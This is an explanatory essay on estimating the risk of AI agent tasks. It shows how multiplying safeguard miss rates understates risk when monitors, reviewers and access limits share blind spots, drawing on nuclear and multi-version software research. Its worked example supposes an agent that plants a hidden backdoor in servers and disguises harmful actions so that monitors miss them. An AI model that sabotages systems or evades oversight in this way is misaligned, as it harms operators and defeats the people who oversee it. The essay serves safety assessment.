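# Correlated risk factors within a single AI task

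## What is being combined when a task's risk is rated by factors?

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that works on a task by taking actions such as running code, editing files, calling other programs and sending messages. People use the term loosely, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that it is applied both to systems that merely call tools and to systems that pursue a many-step objective by themselves. Anyone who gives an agent a task accepts some probability that it will do serious harm while working on it, and for a few tasks the harm could be catastrophic. The threshold for "catastrophic" is a convention. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a policy report on how people could lose control of AI systems, sets it at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure it takes from a 2011 American national risk assessment and adjusts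 for inflation.

A single estimate of that probability is hard to make and harder to check, so assessors sometimes break it up. They rate a few features of the task, called risk factors, one at a time (how independently the agent works, for how long, with what access, and how well someone watches it), turn each rating into a number, and multiply the numbers. The factors are correlated, in the loose everyday sense, when they do not vary or act independently of one another. The product can then be wrong, in some cases by orders of magnitude. Whether it is too high, too low or accurate depends on exactly what was multiplied.

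### The four factors

Autonomy is how far an agent selects and carries out actions without a person's involvement. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as a design decision. They illustrate this with an agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same across five levels of autonomy, as does the user's request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. At the highest, the agent plans, downloads data, runs the analysis and writes the report, while the user has activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

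Task horizon is how long a task runs, in steps or in time. A horizon given in time should specify whether it measures the agent's running time or the time a person would need, because an agent may finish in an hour what would take a skilled engineer two days. The horizon alone changes if an agent that fixes one software bug is instead assigned four hundred similar ones over a week of running time, with the same access, approvals and monitor. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of the software that developers build around models to make agents, treats horizon and autonomy separately because they strain different parts of the system. A long horizon strains memory and control, since plans, failed attempts and partial results have to outlast a single prompt, while high autonomy strains verification, logging and recovery.

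Affordances are the tools, permissions, data and connections through which an agent can act in a given task. *The Loss of Control Playbook* separates the resources in an agent's environment from its authorisation to use them, but for rating a task it is simpler to treat both as affordances. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but might run all day in the background without supervision, so its affordances are narrow and its autonomy is high. They also describe an agent that has many tools but may stop to ask for feedback before it acts, so its affordances are broad and its autonomy is low. Affordances are also separate from the model itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that access to a database or an outside service changes what a deployed system can do without changing its parameters. It also warns that operators may widen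 an agent's access after deployment, so an initial rating may become outdated.

Monitoring quality is the chance that someone or something notices harmful behaviour in time to stop it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes the automated version, a system that tracks an agent's behaviour in real time, flags anomalies, and either halts the agent or calls a human. A complete log that an engineer reads the next morning is good evidence, but it can't stop a deletion that took one second. Monitoring quality can change while the agent, task, access and approvals stay the same, as when a monitor that used to get an end-of-day summary now sees each command before it runs. Deployed products differ a good deal in what they let people see. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), six show summaries of the agent's reasoning without detailed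 records of its tool use, and twelve offer no usage monitoring, or only a notice once the user hits a rate limit.

Human approval affects both autonomy and monitoring quality, so the two need to be separated carefully. One way is to treat whether the agent has to ask as autonomy, and whether the approver would notice a harmful request as monitoring quality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) instead rates the agent's real autonomy above the stated level where approvals are pro forma. Either method works, provided the assessor does not count a weak approval step under both factors. With either one, the assessor can use the paper's checks, which are to time the approvals, count how many proposals the reviewer edits or rejects, and plant some materially wrong proposals (with a block that stops them from taking effect) to see whether the reviewer catches them.

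### Why rate the task and not the agent?

*The Loss of Control Playbook* explains why an agent's capabilities and inclinations are not yet a workable basis for rating risk, although an assessor would surely prefer to know them. Researchers do not agree on which capabilities and inclinations could lead to a loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up, or at what level any of them becomes dangerous. There is also no accepted way to account for several moderate capabilities in combination. A company that rents a model from a developer is usually in a worse position still, because it cannot look inside the model.

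The company chooses the task's features, can write them down, and can change them. These features also help show how risky the task is. The *Playbook* compares a military AI system that only scans and transcribes archival documents with one used in targeting. Both belong to the same institution, but a malfunction in the second could have far worse consequences.

The four ratings don't measure how likely a particular agent is to attempt harm. Two agents with quite different inclinations get the same score if they do the same job under the same conditions, so the probability of an attempt has to come from another source, usually judgement.

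### From a rating to a number

The nuclear industry has done this kind of arithmetic for decades, with human operators in the place of AI agents. SPAR-H, a method that analysts at the US nuclear regulator use to estimate how often plant operators make mistakes, starts from a base probability of error and adjusts it for eight features of the situation, such as stress, complexity and available time. For a simple action like pressing a button the base is 0.001, according to Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*. The analyst rates each feature, and each rating has a fixed multiplier. For complexity, nominal means 1, moderate means 2 and high means 5. Stress has the same three multipliers. A highly complex action (5) under high but not extreme stress (2) therefore gets

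$$0.001 \times 5 \times 2 = 0.01.$$

Enough bad ratings can push such a product past 1, which no probability can be. With $p_0$ for the base and $M$ for the product of the multipliers, SPAR-H then uses

$$p = \frac{p_0 M}{p_0(M-1)+1}.$$

For $p_0 = 0.001$ and $M = 2000$, plain multiplication gives 2 and the formula gives about 0.67. The formula multiplies the odds of an error, $p/(1-p)$, by $M$, while plain multiplication multiplies the probability. The odds and the probability are almost equal when the probability is small.

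A rating can also turn into a probability directly. An assessor might decide that a "good" monitor is one that stops nine harmful actions out of ten, which gives it a miss rate of 0.1, the miss rate being the probability that a safeguard fails to stop a harmful action it is tested on. A multiplier and a miss rate look alike on the page, but they are different things. The multiplier rescales a base probability and means nothing without one. The miss rate is the probability of an event, and the reason to multiply several of them is to get a joint probability, the probability that all of the events happen. (Some schemes for AI agents, such as *AURA* (2025) and the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), weight or average their scores and arrive at an index or a tier.)

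Both kinds of number are only as reliable as their source. Boring and Blackman wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* in 2007 because the method's documentation didn't clearly explain where the multipliers came from, and by then regulators and industry were using them widely. Multipliers for AI tasks would at first be based on far less operating experience.

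### A two-week task

Suppose a company gives an agent two weeks of running time to replace the company's software deployment system, which installs its engineers' code on live servers. Autonomy is high because the agent makes its own plan and asks an engineer to approve only consequential changes. Two weeks is also a long horizon. Affordances are wide because the work requires the ability to change build scripts and use some of the credentials for the servers.

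Three safeguard layers stand between a harmful attempt and actual harm. An automated monitor reads the agent's commands. An engineer reviews its proposed changes. Access limits keep it away from whatever the job does not require. The assessor puts the probability of a harmful attempt at 0.02, meaning that at some point in the two weeks the agent tries something that would do severe harm if nothing stopped it, for example building a hidden way into every server that the new system touches. In tests each layer missed one harmful action in ten. Then

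$$0.02 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.00002,$$

or one in 50,000. All of these numbers are illustrative. Nobody measured them, and their main virtue is that they are easy to multiply.

This is naive multiplication, which treats each number as if it were independent of the others. The calculation includes all four factors. Autonomy and horizon enter mostly through the 0.02, because an agent that works alone for longer has more chances to attempt something. The monitor and the human review represent monitoring quality, and the access limits represent affordances.

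A result this small should make the assessor a little uneasy even before they consider correlation. Whaley and colleagues suggest that analysts never put a single human error probability below 0.00001. They reason that a man in his forties has roughly a one-in-a-million chance per hour of dying from a heart attack, so when an analyst calculates an error probability of one in a million, causes outside the model matter as much as those inside it. The deployment example has such outside causes too, since someone might switch the monitor off for maintenance and forget to switch it back on.

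### Three things that "correlated factors" can mean

People who object that the factors in such a product are correlated may be making any of three claims, some more serious than others.

One claim is that risk factors are correlated across tasks, so that tasks with wide affordances may also tend to have poor monitoring. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar claim, that people become less able to monitor and correct agents as the agents gain capability and broader tool access. *Impact of Correlation between Performance Shaping Factors on Their Multipliers* (Takao, Takeda and Kitada, 2022) reproduces correlation coefficients that an earlier study calculated from trouble reports at Korean nuclear plants: 0.588 between complexity and stress, and 0.651 between available time and stress.

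Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Letting the deployment agent change live servers directly may hardly raise the risk if a careful engineer approves every command, but may raise it tenfold if nobody approves anything. No single multiplier for "wide access" can be right in both cases. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn revenue entirely by itself with one that needs a user to click "approve" first. A safety framework may rate the second as safer, but the two carry about the same risk if the user simply approves. How much the lower autonomy reduces risk depends on the quality of the approval.

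Then there is dependence, where failures happen together within one task. Whaley and colleagues define it for two events A and B by

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A \mid B)\,P(B) \neq P(A)\,P(B),$$

where $P(A \mid B)$ is the probability of A once B has happened. Suppose the automated monitor and the reviewing engineer both rely on the log that the agent keeps of its own work. One missing line gets past both of them. Whaley and colleagues describe a human counterpart, a second checker who knows and trusts the operator and does the check without a form. Dependence is what the 0.00002 is most exposed to. Each 0.1 can be perfectly accurate, as a measurement of one layer tested alone, and the product of the three can still be far too low.

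### When ratings merely go together

A correlation between factor ratings across tasks does not by itself change the product for a rated task. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the base risk is 0.001, that high autonomy multiplies it by 5 and poor monitoring by 4, and that these multipliers are correct and do not interact. Two companies each have a hundred tasks. The two ratings are unrelated at company A but nearly always go together at company B. A task with both high autonomy and poor monitoring has a risk of 0.02 at either company.

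| Autonomy | Monitoring | Risk of one task | Tasks at A | Tasks at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | good | 0.001 | 25 | 45 |
| low | poor | 0.004 | 25 | 5 |
| high | good | 0.005 | 25 | 5 |
| high | poor | 0.020 | 25 | 45 |

A task with high autonomy and poor monitoring has a risk of 0.020 at either company. B has many more such tasks, but that doesn't change the risk of this one. Once both ratings are known, the correlation between them provides no further information about the task's risk.

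Correlation between the factors matters to someone who does not know the ratings, or who wants the risk of the whole portfolio. The average multiplier is 3 for autonomy and 2.5 for monitoring at both companies, so multiplying the averages gives a risk of 0.0075 per task. That is the true average at A, but the true average at B is 0.0099, about a third higher, because bad ratings on the two factors tend to occur on the same tasks.

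The exception is double counting, where two ratings record the same fact. With AI agents, this can happen simply because the factors' definitions overlap. *Recursive Governance* (2026) rates autonomy from 1 to 5 on a scale whose steps describe human review, with explicit approval for every action at 1, a daily look at the logs at 3, and no review of individual actions at 5. An assessor who gives a task a 5 and then also marks its monitoring as poor because nobody reviews the actions has counted the same lack of review twice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, lists "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)" as a single source of risk. This is harmless in a list, but an assessor who rated oversight and autonomy separately and multiplied the ratings would count the overlap twice. Partnership on AI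 includes persistent memory and extended planning under affordances, so an assessor who borrows its table could easily rate the agent's ability to do long tasks there and then rate the horizon as well.

Double counting can also enter through the multipliers. If the multiplier of 5 for high complexity came from records in which complex situations were usually stressful too, part of the fivefold rise is due to stress. Takao and colleagues use the correlation of 0.588 to separate the two effects, which leaves a multiplier of 2.59 for complexity alone. An analyst who rates both complexity and stress at their worst gets 25 by multiplying the original values, but only about 6.7 with the separated ones. The exact figures are uncertain because the calculation assumes that the multipliers follow a normal distribution with equal spread, and the origins of the multipliers are too unclear to show whether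 the original 5 included any effect of stress. It is easier to trust the direction of the correction, since double counting exaggerates the effect of a feature whether it raises or lowers the risk. For example, the SPAR-H multiplier of 0.1 for a very obvious diagnosis rises to 0.19 after the same correction.

*The SPAR-H Human Reliability Analysis Method* acknowledges the problem and offers an adjustment factor to reduce it. Whaley and colleagues rely more on a rule of judgement: the analyst should mark down both time and complexity only when each would be a problem in its own right. Time is the problem when a crew has only five minutes to act, and complexity is the problem when several systems fail at once and the plant responds inexplicably. The same rule applies to the access limits in the deployment example. An assessor who lowered the 0.02 to 0.01 because the agent cannot reach the customer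 database, and then multiplied by 0.1 for the access limits that keep it out, would be counting the same barrier twice.

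## When does multiplying probabilities give the wrong answer?

The deployment example multiplied four probabilities and arrived at 0.00002. Multiplying was not in itself the mistake. The chain rule of probability expresses the joint probability of any events, dependent or not, as a product. Write $A$ for the event that the agent attempts something harmful, $M$ for the monitor missing it, $E$ for the engineer missing it and $L$ for the access limits failing to block it. Then

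$$P(A, M, E, L) = P(A)\,P(M \mid A)\,P(E \mid A, M)\,P(L \mid A, M, E).$$

Each factor is conditional on all the events before it. The engineer's factor is the probability of missing a harmful action that the monitor has already missed. The assessor put in something else, the 0.1 from a test of the engineer alone, which is a miss rate over all harmful actions. If the log that the engineer shares with the monitor makes the engineer miss half of whatever the monitor missed, while the access limits still fail one time in ten, the product becomes

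$$0.02 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.0001,$$

which is five times the original figure. An assessor can measure the 0.5 directly by showing the engineer only those planted actions that got past the monitor. This is expensive, since a monitor that misses one action in ten leaves the engineer only 100 out of every 1,000.

### Averages hide the hard tasks

If some tasks make harmful actions harder for every layer to notice, that alone can raise conditional miss rates above unconditional ones, even if the layers share no log and have no contact.

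Let $a$ and $b$ be the miss rates of two layers on a particular task. Both vary from task to task, around averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. Assume conditional independence, which here means that for someone who knows the task, a miss by one layer carries no information about the other. On any one task, both layers then miss with probability $ab$. To average this over tasks, write each rate as its average plus a deviation and multiply out:

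$$ab = \bar a\,\bar b + \bar a\,(b-\bar b) + \bar b\,(a-\bar a) + (a-\bar a)(b-\bar b).$$

The deviations cancel out over all tasks, so the two middle terms average to zero. The average of the last term is, by definition, the covariance of $a$ and $b$. Writing $\mathrm{E}$ with square brackets for an average over tasks,

$$\mathrm{E}[ab] = \bar a\,\bar b + \mathrm{Cov}(a,b).$$

The product of the averages is right only if the covariance is zero. It is too low if the two rates tend to rise together, and too high if one tends to rise where the other falls. (A positive covariance between the multipliers is what made company B's average risk higher than the product of its averages.)

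Now suppose that two layers each miss 1% of harmful actions on nine tasks in ten, and 50% on the tenth.

| | Share of tasks | One layer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 90% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard task | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| All tasks | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% |

Each layer misses 5.9% of actions on average, and multiplying the rates for two layers gives a joint miss rate of 0.35%. The true joint rate is 2.5%, about seven times higher, because a miss by the first layer is evidence that the task is hard. Hard tasks account for 85% of the first layer's misses, so the second layer misses 43% of the actions that the first one missed, not 5.9%. The error grows as layers are added. With three layers, multiplying the averages gives 0.02%, while the true rate is 1.25%, about sixty times higher.

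The correct figure of 2.5% still doesn't describe any single task well. Both layers miss together 25% of the time on a hard task, but only once in 10,000 on an ordinary one. An assessor should therefore find each layer's miss rate on tasks like the one at hand and multiply those rates. If the assessor can't tell which type of task it is, the next best method is to multiply the rates within each type and then average the results across types, which gives the 2.5%. Averaging each layer's miss rate across types before multiplying gives 0.35%, which is wrong for the hard task, the ordinary task and the mixture.

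Conditioning works only as well as the categories separate tasks with different miss rates. If half of the "hard" tasks have a miss rate of 20% and the other half 80%, the average is 50% and multiplying gives 25%, but the joint miss rate is 34%. The misses still covary within the category, so the assessor has to split it again or accept the error.

### Why separately built programs fail together

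Software engineers met this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they hoped to make critical programs reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. All the versions run, and a majority vote decides the output. If the versions failed independently, a few mediocre programs could be combined into a highly reliable system.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a memorandum from the American space agency NASA, explained why they would not. In their model, writing a program amounts to drawing one at random from all the programs that programmers might write to the same specification. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that fail on it. Two teams that never speak to each other make two independent draws, so on input $x$ both programs fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over the inputs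 that occur in use, the probability that both fail is

$$\mathrm{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathrm{E}[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where the variance $\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$ is the covariance of $\theta$ with itself. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. The independence of the teams therefore doesn't make their programs' failures independent. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the condition is a matter of chance, each coin comes up tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.26 and not 0.25, although neither coin affects the other.

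That difference is tiny because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. When failures are rare, the relative difference can be very large. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. On one input, which makes up 99% of use, no program ever fails, while on the rarer ones between 10% and 70% of programs fail. A single program fails with probability 0.0058. Squaring this gives 0.0000336, but the true probability that two programs both fail is 0.0037, more than a hundred times as high. If the first program fails, the second also fails 64% of the time. A low average failure rate therefore doesn't rule out dependence, because the failures may all occur on the same few inputs.

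Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice, so they assumed a distribution they thought reasonable, in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail and the hardest input in 100,000 causes 10% of programs to fail. Bringing the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five versions if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen in their model.

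A single difficulty function $\theta$ describes all of these programs because they come from the same process, but each safeguard layer, such as an automated monitor, a human reviewer or an access limit, has its own difficulty function. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions built by deliberately different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance between two difficulty functions. Because this covariance can be negative, they concluded that diverse versions can in theory do better than independent ones.

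Suppose the two layers from the table each still miss 50% of the time on one task in ten and 1% on the rest, but the tasks that are hard for one layer are easy for the other. Each layer's average miss rate is still 5.9%, and the product of the averages is still 0.35%. But the layers now miss together only 0.11% of the time, so multiplying the averages overstates the joint rate by a factor of about three.

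Safeguards that work by different mechanisms can still fail on the same actions. For example, an action that uses a permission the job needs gets past an access limit and also looks ordinary to a monitor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the covariance formula to AI systems that write code and AI systems that check it. To test whether a given pair is independent, it proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on flaws the writer produced by its miss rate on flaws planted from elsewhere. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio above 1 means the two share blind spots. Ghanem expects a high ratio where both systems come from similar models and training data, but presents this as a hypothesis and has not measured it across writing, defending and testing.

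### The experiments

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine each wrote a program from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work with one another. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different 200, so that the tests would not filter out faults the programs shared. All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and any difference from a reference program in any of 241 output values counted as a failure.

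Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. The paper does not state how many such inputs to expect if the programs failed independently, but its test statistic implies about 126, a tenth of the observed number. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed together.

Programs written on different campuses also failed together, so a shared campus doesn't explain the coincident failures. In a million inputs, one of the Virginia programs failed 2,297 times and one of the Irvine programs failed 936 times. If their failures were unrelated, they would have coincided about twice, but they coincided 325 times. The errors are consistent with the idea that some inputs are harder than others. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student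 forgot the case in which the point treated as the corner of the angle lies between the other two. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of the same inputs. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers in a questionnaire about which parts of the problem had been difficult.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It kept the specification, the 200-test entry requirement and the million random inputs. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Forty-eight programs passed the entry tests, and 27 of those never failed. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

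The ratio of 3.7 is lower than Knight and Leveson's factor of ten, but the pooled figure is a little misleading because a single program that failed 10,469 times accounts for about 85 of the 115 coincidences expected under independence. Among the thirteen programs in Pascal, the language of the original experiment, fewer than three coincidences would be expected under independence, and 419 occurred.

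Ron and colleagues also compared the failing programs in pairs, which bears more directly on safeguards. The 21 programs with at least one failure form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different agent system helped only slightly. Failures were identical in 65% of pairs from the same system and 55% of pairs from different systems. Many agents made the same geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

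Redundancy still helped in both experiments. Littlewood and colleagues report that the average two-out-of-three system built from the student programs was about ten times more reliable than the average single program, although some of these systems were worse than some single programs. Among the agents' programs, majority voting in groups of three cut the mean number of failures per million from 387 to 131. The worst groups still failed 419 times, and voting can't do much when two of the three programs share the same mistake.

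Both experiments used a single, rather small programming problem, and neither tested a monitor or a reviewer. They are good evidence that separate development does not produce independent failures, but they provide no number that an assessor could apply to the deployment agent's three layers.

### Can an assessor tell which tasks are hard?

Conditioning on difficulty requires some way of knowing it, which can be tricky, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows. Jo and colleagues studied whether language models agree more than they should, using among other data the answers of 72 models to 14,042 exam questions. Earlier studies had compared the models' agreement with what their overall accuracy would predict and found a strong excess. When Jo and colleagues also accounted for the estimated difficulty of each question, much of the excess disappeared and some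 correlations turned slightly negative.

The difficulty estimates come from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share looks the same as a hard question. The models may therefore not be nearly independent, even if they appear so after allowing for difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably have much in common, the correlation between them fell to the level of noise. It returned as they added other companies' models to the difficulty estimates. They also prove that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, however strongly correlated, some set of hidden difficulties makes the answers conditionally independent. They could not tell whether the 72 models are nearly independent given difficulty or share mistakes that were counted as difficulty.

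The joint failure rate is the same whether models all get a question wrong because it is difficult or because they share blind spots. A difficulty estimate helps a risk assessor only if they have it before the task runs, perhaps from a rule such as "changes to build scripts are hard to review", and have tested the layers separately on tasks of that type. A difficulty label assigned after seeing which actions got through can explain the failures, but the assessor can't use it to multiply probabilities in advance.

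### One unknown number used several times

The same error occurs when the miss rates do not vary from task to task but the assessor is unsure what they are. Apostolakis and Kaplan pointed out this pitfall in 1981 for nuclear risk calculations that use one uncertain failure rate for several similar components.

Return to the three layers around the deployment agent, and suppose that they really do fail independently of one another. How often each one fails depends on how well this agent can disguise a harmful action. The assessor is 90% confident that it does so badly, in which case each layer misses 5% of harmful actions. There is a 10% chance that it does so well, and then each layer misses 55%. The average miss rate is

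$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 0.1,$$

the same figure as before. But the probability that all three layers miss is

$$0.9 \times 0.05^3 + 0.1 \times 0.55^3 \approx 0.017,$$

about seventeen times the 0.001 that comes from cubing the average. With the 0.02 for an attempt, the risk of the task rises from one in 50,000 to about one in 3,000.

The agent's skill at disguise is fixed, so the covariance here reflects the assessor's uncertainty about that skill. If one estimate is too low, the other two are too low for the same reason. Testing the agent's skill would shrink the covariance without any change to the safeguards. Until someone does that, the assessor should do the whole calculation for each possible skill level and then average the results. Nearly all of the 0.017 comes from the possibility the assessor considered 10% likely, so using only a best guess of "probably about 5%"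 leaves out most of the risk.

### When one failure is enough

In the cases above, harm required every layer to fail. The probability of an attempt has a different structure, because the agent takes thousands of steps and one of them is enough. For two events,

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B).$$

Dependence that raises the probability that both layers miss lowers the probability that at least one misses. For the two layers in the table, the probability that both miss is 2.5%, compared with 0.35% under independence, and the probability that at least one misses is 9.3%, compared with 11.5%.

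Over many steps the effect can be large. Let the hazard be the probability that a step goes wrong if no earlier one has. With a constant hazard of 1 in 100,000 and 10,000 steps, the probability that something goes wrong is

$$1 - (1 - 0.00001)^{10000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

Now suppose that 99% of runs carry no risk and the other 1% carry all of it, perhaps because the agent misread its instructions at the start of those runs. For the average hazard over all runs to stay at 1 in 100,000 per step, the hazard in the bad runs has to be 1 in 1,000 per step. A bad run of 10,000 steps then almost certainly goes wrong, so the overall chance of a run going wrong is about 1%.

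If the agent carries on after the first bad step, the average is still one bad step for every ten runs, but the bad steps now come about ten at a time, in one run out of a hundred. Clustering lowers the probability that any harm occurs, which is the relevant quantity for a catastrophe, but it does not lower the average cost for someone who pays for each broken server.

The reduction also depends on bad runs containing several bad steps. Suppose three layers together stop 999 out of 1,000 attempts, with each attempt's outcome independent of the others. Even a bad run, with its ten attempts, then has only a 1% chance of one getting through. The probability of harm is about 0.01% whether or not the attempts are clustered, because more than one attempt rarely succeeds in either case. Assuming independence between steps is therefore a cautious simplification if the steps are positively dependent,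 and it changes the result little for very rare events. Assuming independence between layers that share weaknesses underestimates the risk, and the error can be larger when failures are rarer.

Eckhardt and Lee show that adding program versions to a majority vote makes the vote more likely to be wrong on inputs where more than half of all programs fail. A safeguard that acts only when most of its monitors agree has the same weakness. If a single alarm is enough to stop the agent, however, adding a monitor can't increase the probability that all of them miss a problem.

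### Is the hazard constant?

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a constant-hazard model of agent failure, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. If the model is right, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks should succeed on 81% of two-hour tasks. The model describes failure to complete the work. Attempts at serious harm are much rarer and may not follow the same pattern.

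Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tests the same idea, measuring task length in steps. Nine language models, most of them small or old by current standards, did artificial tasks such as keeping track of account balances or following a hidden chain of links with a tool. For each of 36 combinations of model and task, Mittal compared several shapes for the decline in success. The constant-hazard shape fitted best in 28 of them. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply.

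Within the runs, though, errors were spread very unevenly. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and an agent that had made one error rarely recovered. Mittal infers from this that the hazard rises during a run, but that may not follow, because the averages include steps after the first error. Accuracy would fall in the same way if the chance of a first error were constant and agents did not recover from it. This would also explain why a constant hazard can fit the success rates so well, since later errors don't change the outcome of a run that has already failed.

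The difference matters when an assessor has to estimate the risk of a long run from tests on short ones. In the example where all the hazard is in 1% of runs, tests of 100 steps would show a failure rate of about 0.095%. Extrapolating to 10,000 steps with a constant hazard predicts 9.1%, while the true figure is 1%. If the hazard instead rises during a run, the same extrapolation is too low. The assessor cannot distinguish these cases from short tests alone, and needs failure rates at several lengths, including some close to the length of the real task. Even those rates are informative only if the agent behaves the same way in the real task as it did in the tests.

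## Does oversight weaken as tasks become longer and more autonomous?

The miss rates for the deployment agent's safeguards also come from tests, which are usually much shorter than two weeks. Oversight could get worse with length in two ways. First, people may watch long tasks less closely. Long horizons and poor monitoring would then go together across tasks, but an assessor who has rated both for the task at hand already has the relevant information. Second, the same monitor may miss a larger share of harmful actions in a long run than in a short one. If so, task length and monitoring interact, and the 0.1 miss rate from short tests would be too low for a two-week task, however carefully it was measured.

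### How closely do people watch?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers evidence on what people actually do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used two sources of data. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single requests to act, such as running a command or looking up a record. Customers' agents made these calls through Anthropic's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. The second is sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data, so Claude classified it.

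Claude found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Complexity is not the same as task length, though writing a compiler does take longer than editing a line. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

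The 20-point difference is uncertain because the two percentages may be off by different amounts for simple and complex tasks. When Anthropic checked classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The 87% and 67% are therefore upper bounds on the involvement visible in a call. Actual oversight could still be higher, since a customer may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

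The bigger limitation for a risk assessor is that Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API calls into the task they belong to. Suppose every complex task takes 300 calls. The call-level figure would be 67% if a person took part in about 200 calls in each task, but also if people followed two-thirds of the tasks from start to finish and nobody looked at the rest.

Sampling calls rather than tasks gives long tasks more weight. If a company fully supervises 90 tasks of 10 calls each and does not supervise another 10 tasks of 1,000 calls each, it supervises 90% of its tasks but about 8% of its calls. Neither percentage measures monitoring quality, because a person who takes part in a call may not notice that it is harmful.

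Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions choose full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission, in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch between the agent starting work and stopping. Anthropic's interpretation is that users move from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

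If that is right, autonomy has increased, but monitoring may have improved or worsened. Approval comes before an action, whereas an interruption usually comes after at least part of it, which may be too late. According to Claude's classification, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons is specifically about a dangerous action, although some of the corrections may have been. More frequent interruptions suggest that experienced users pay attention, but they are weak evidence that those users would notice sabotage. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

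The users with 750 sessions also use Claude Code unusually often. The auto-approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have been more willing than most to trust an agent from the start. Some of the rise in auto-approval may also come from people changing a setting they never liked, since Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default.

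Less human involvement can also be harmless if the agent needs less of it. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps prevent misunderstandings, but it would do little to stop an agent that was attempting harm, because that agent would have no reason to ask.

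Claude also scored the risk and autonomy of each API call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over clusters of similar actions. Only a few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy. The riskiest ones tended to involve security, financial transactions or medical information, and Anthropic expects that many were tests.

Few clusters would be high in both risk and autonomy even if people did not limit agents' autonomy when the stakes are high. If 5% of clusters are high in risk, 20% are high in autonomy and the two are unrelated, only 1% will be high in both. To find out whether people do limit autonomy in this way, one would have to compare the number of clusters high in both with the number expected by chance.

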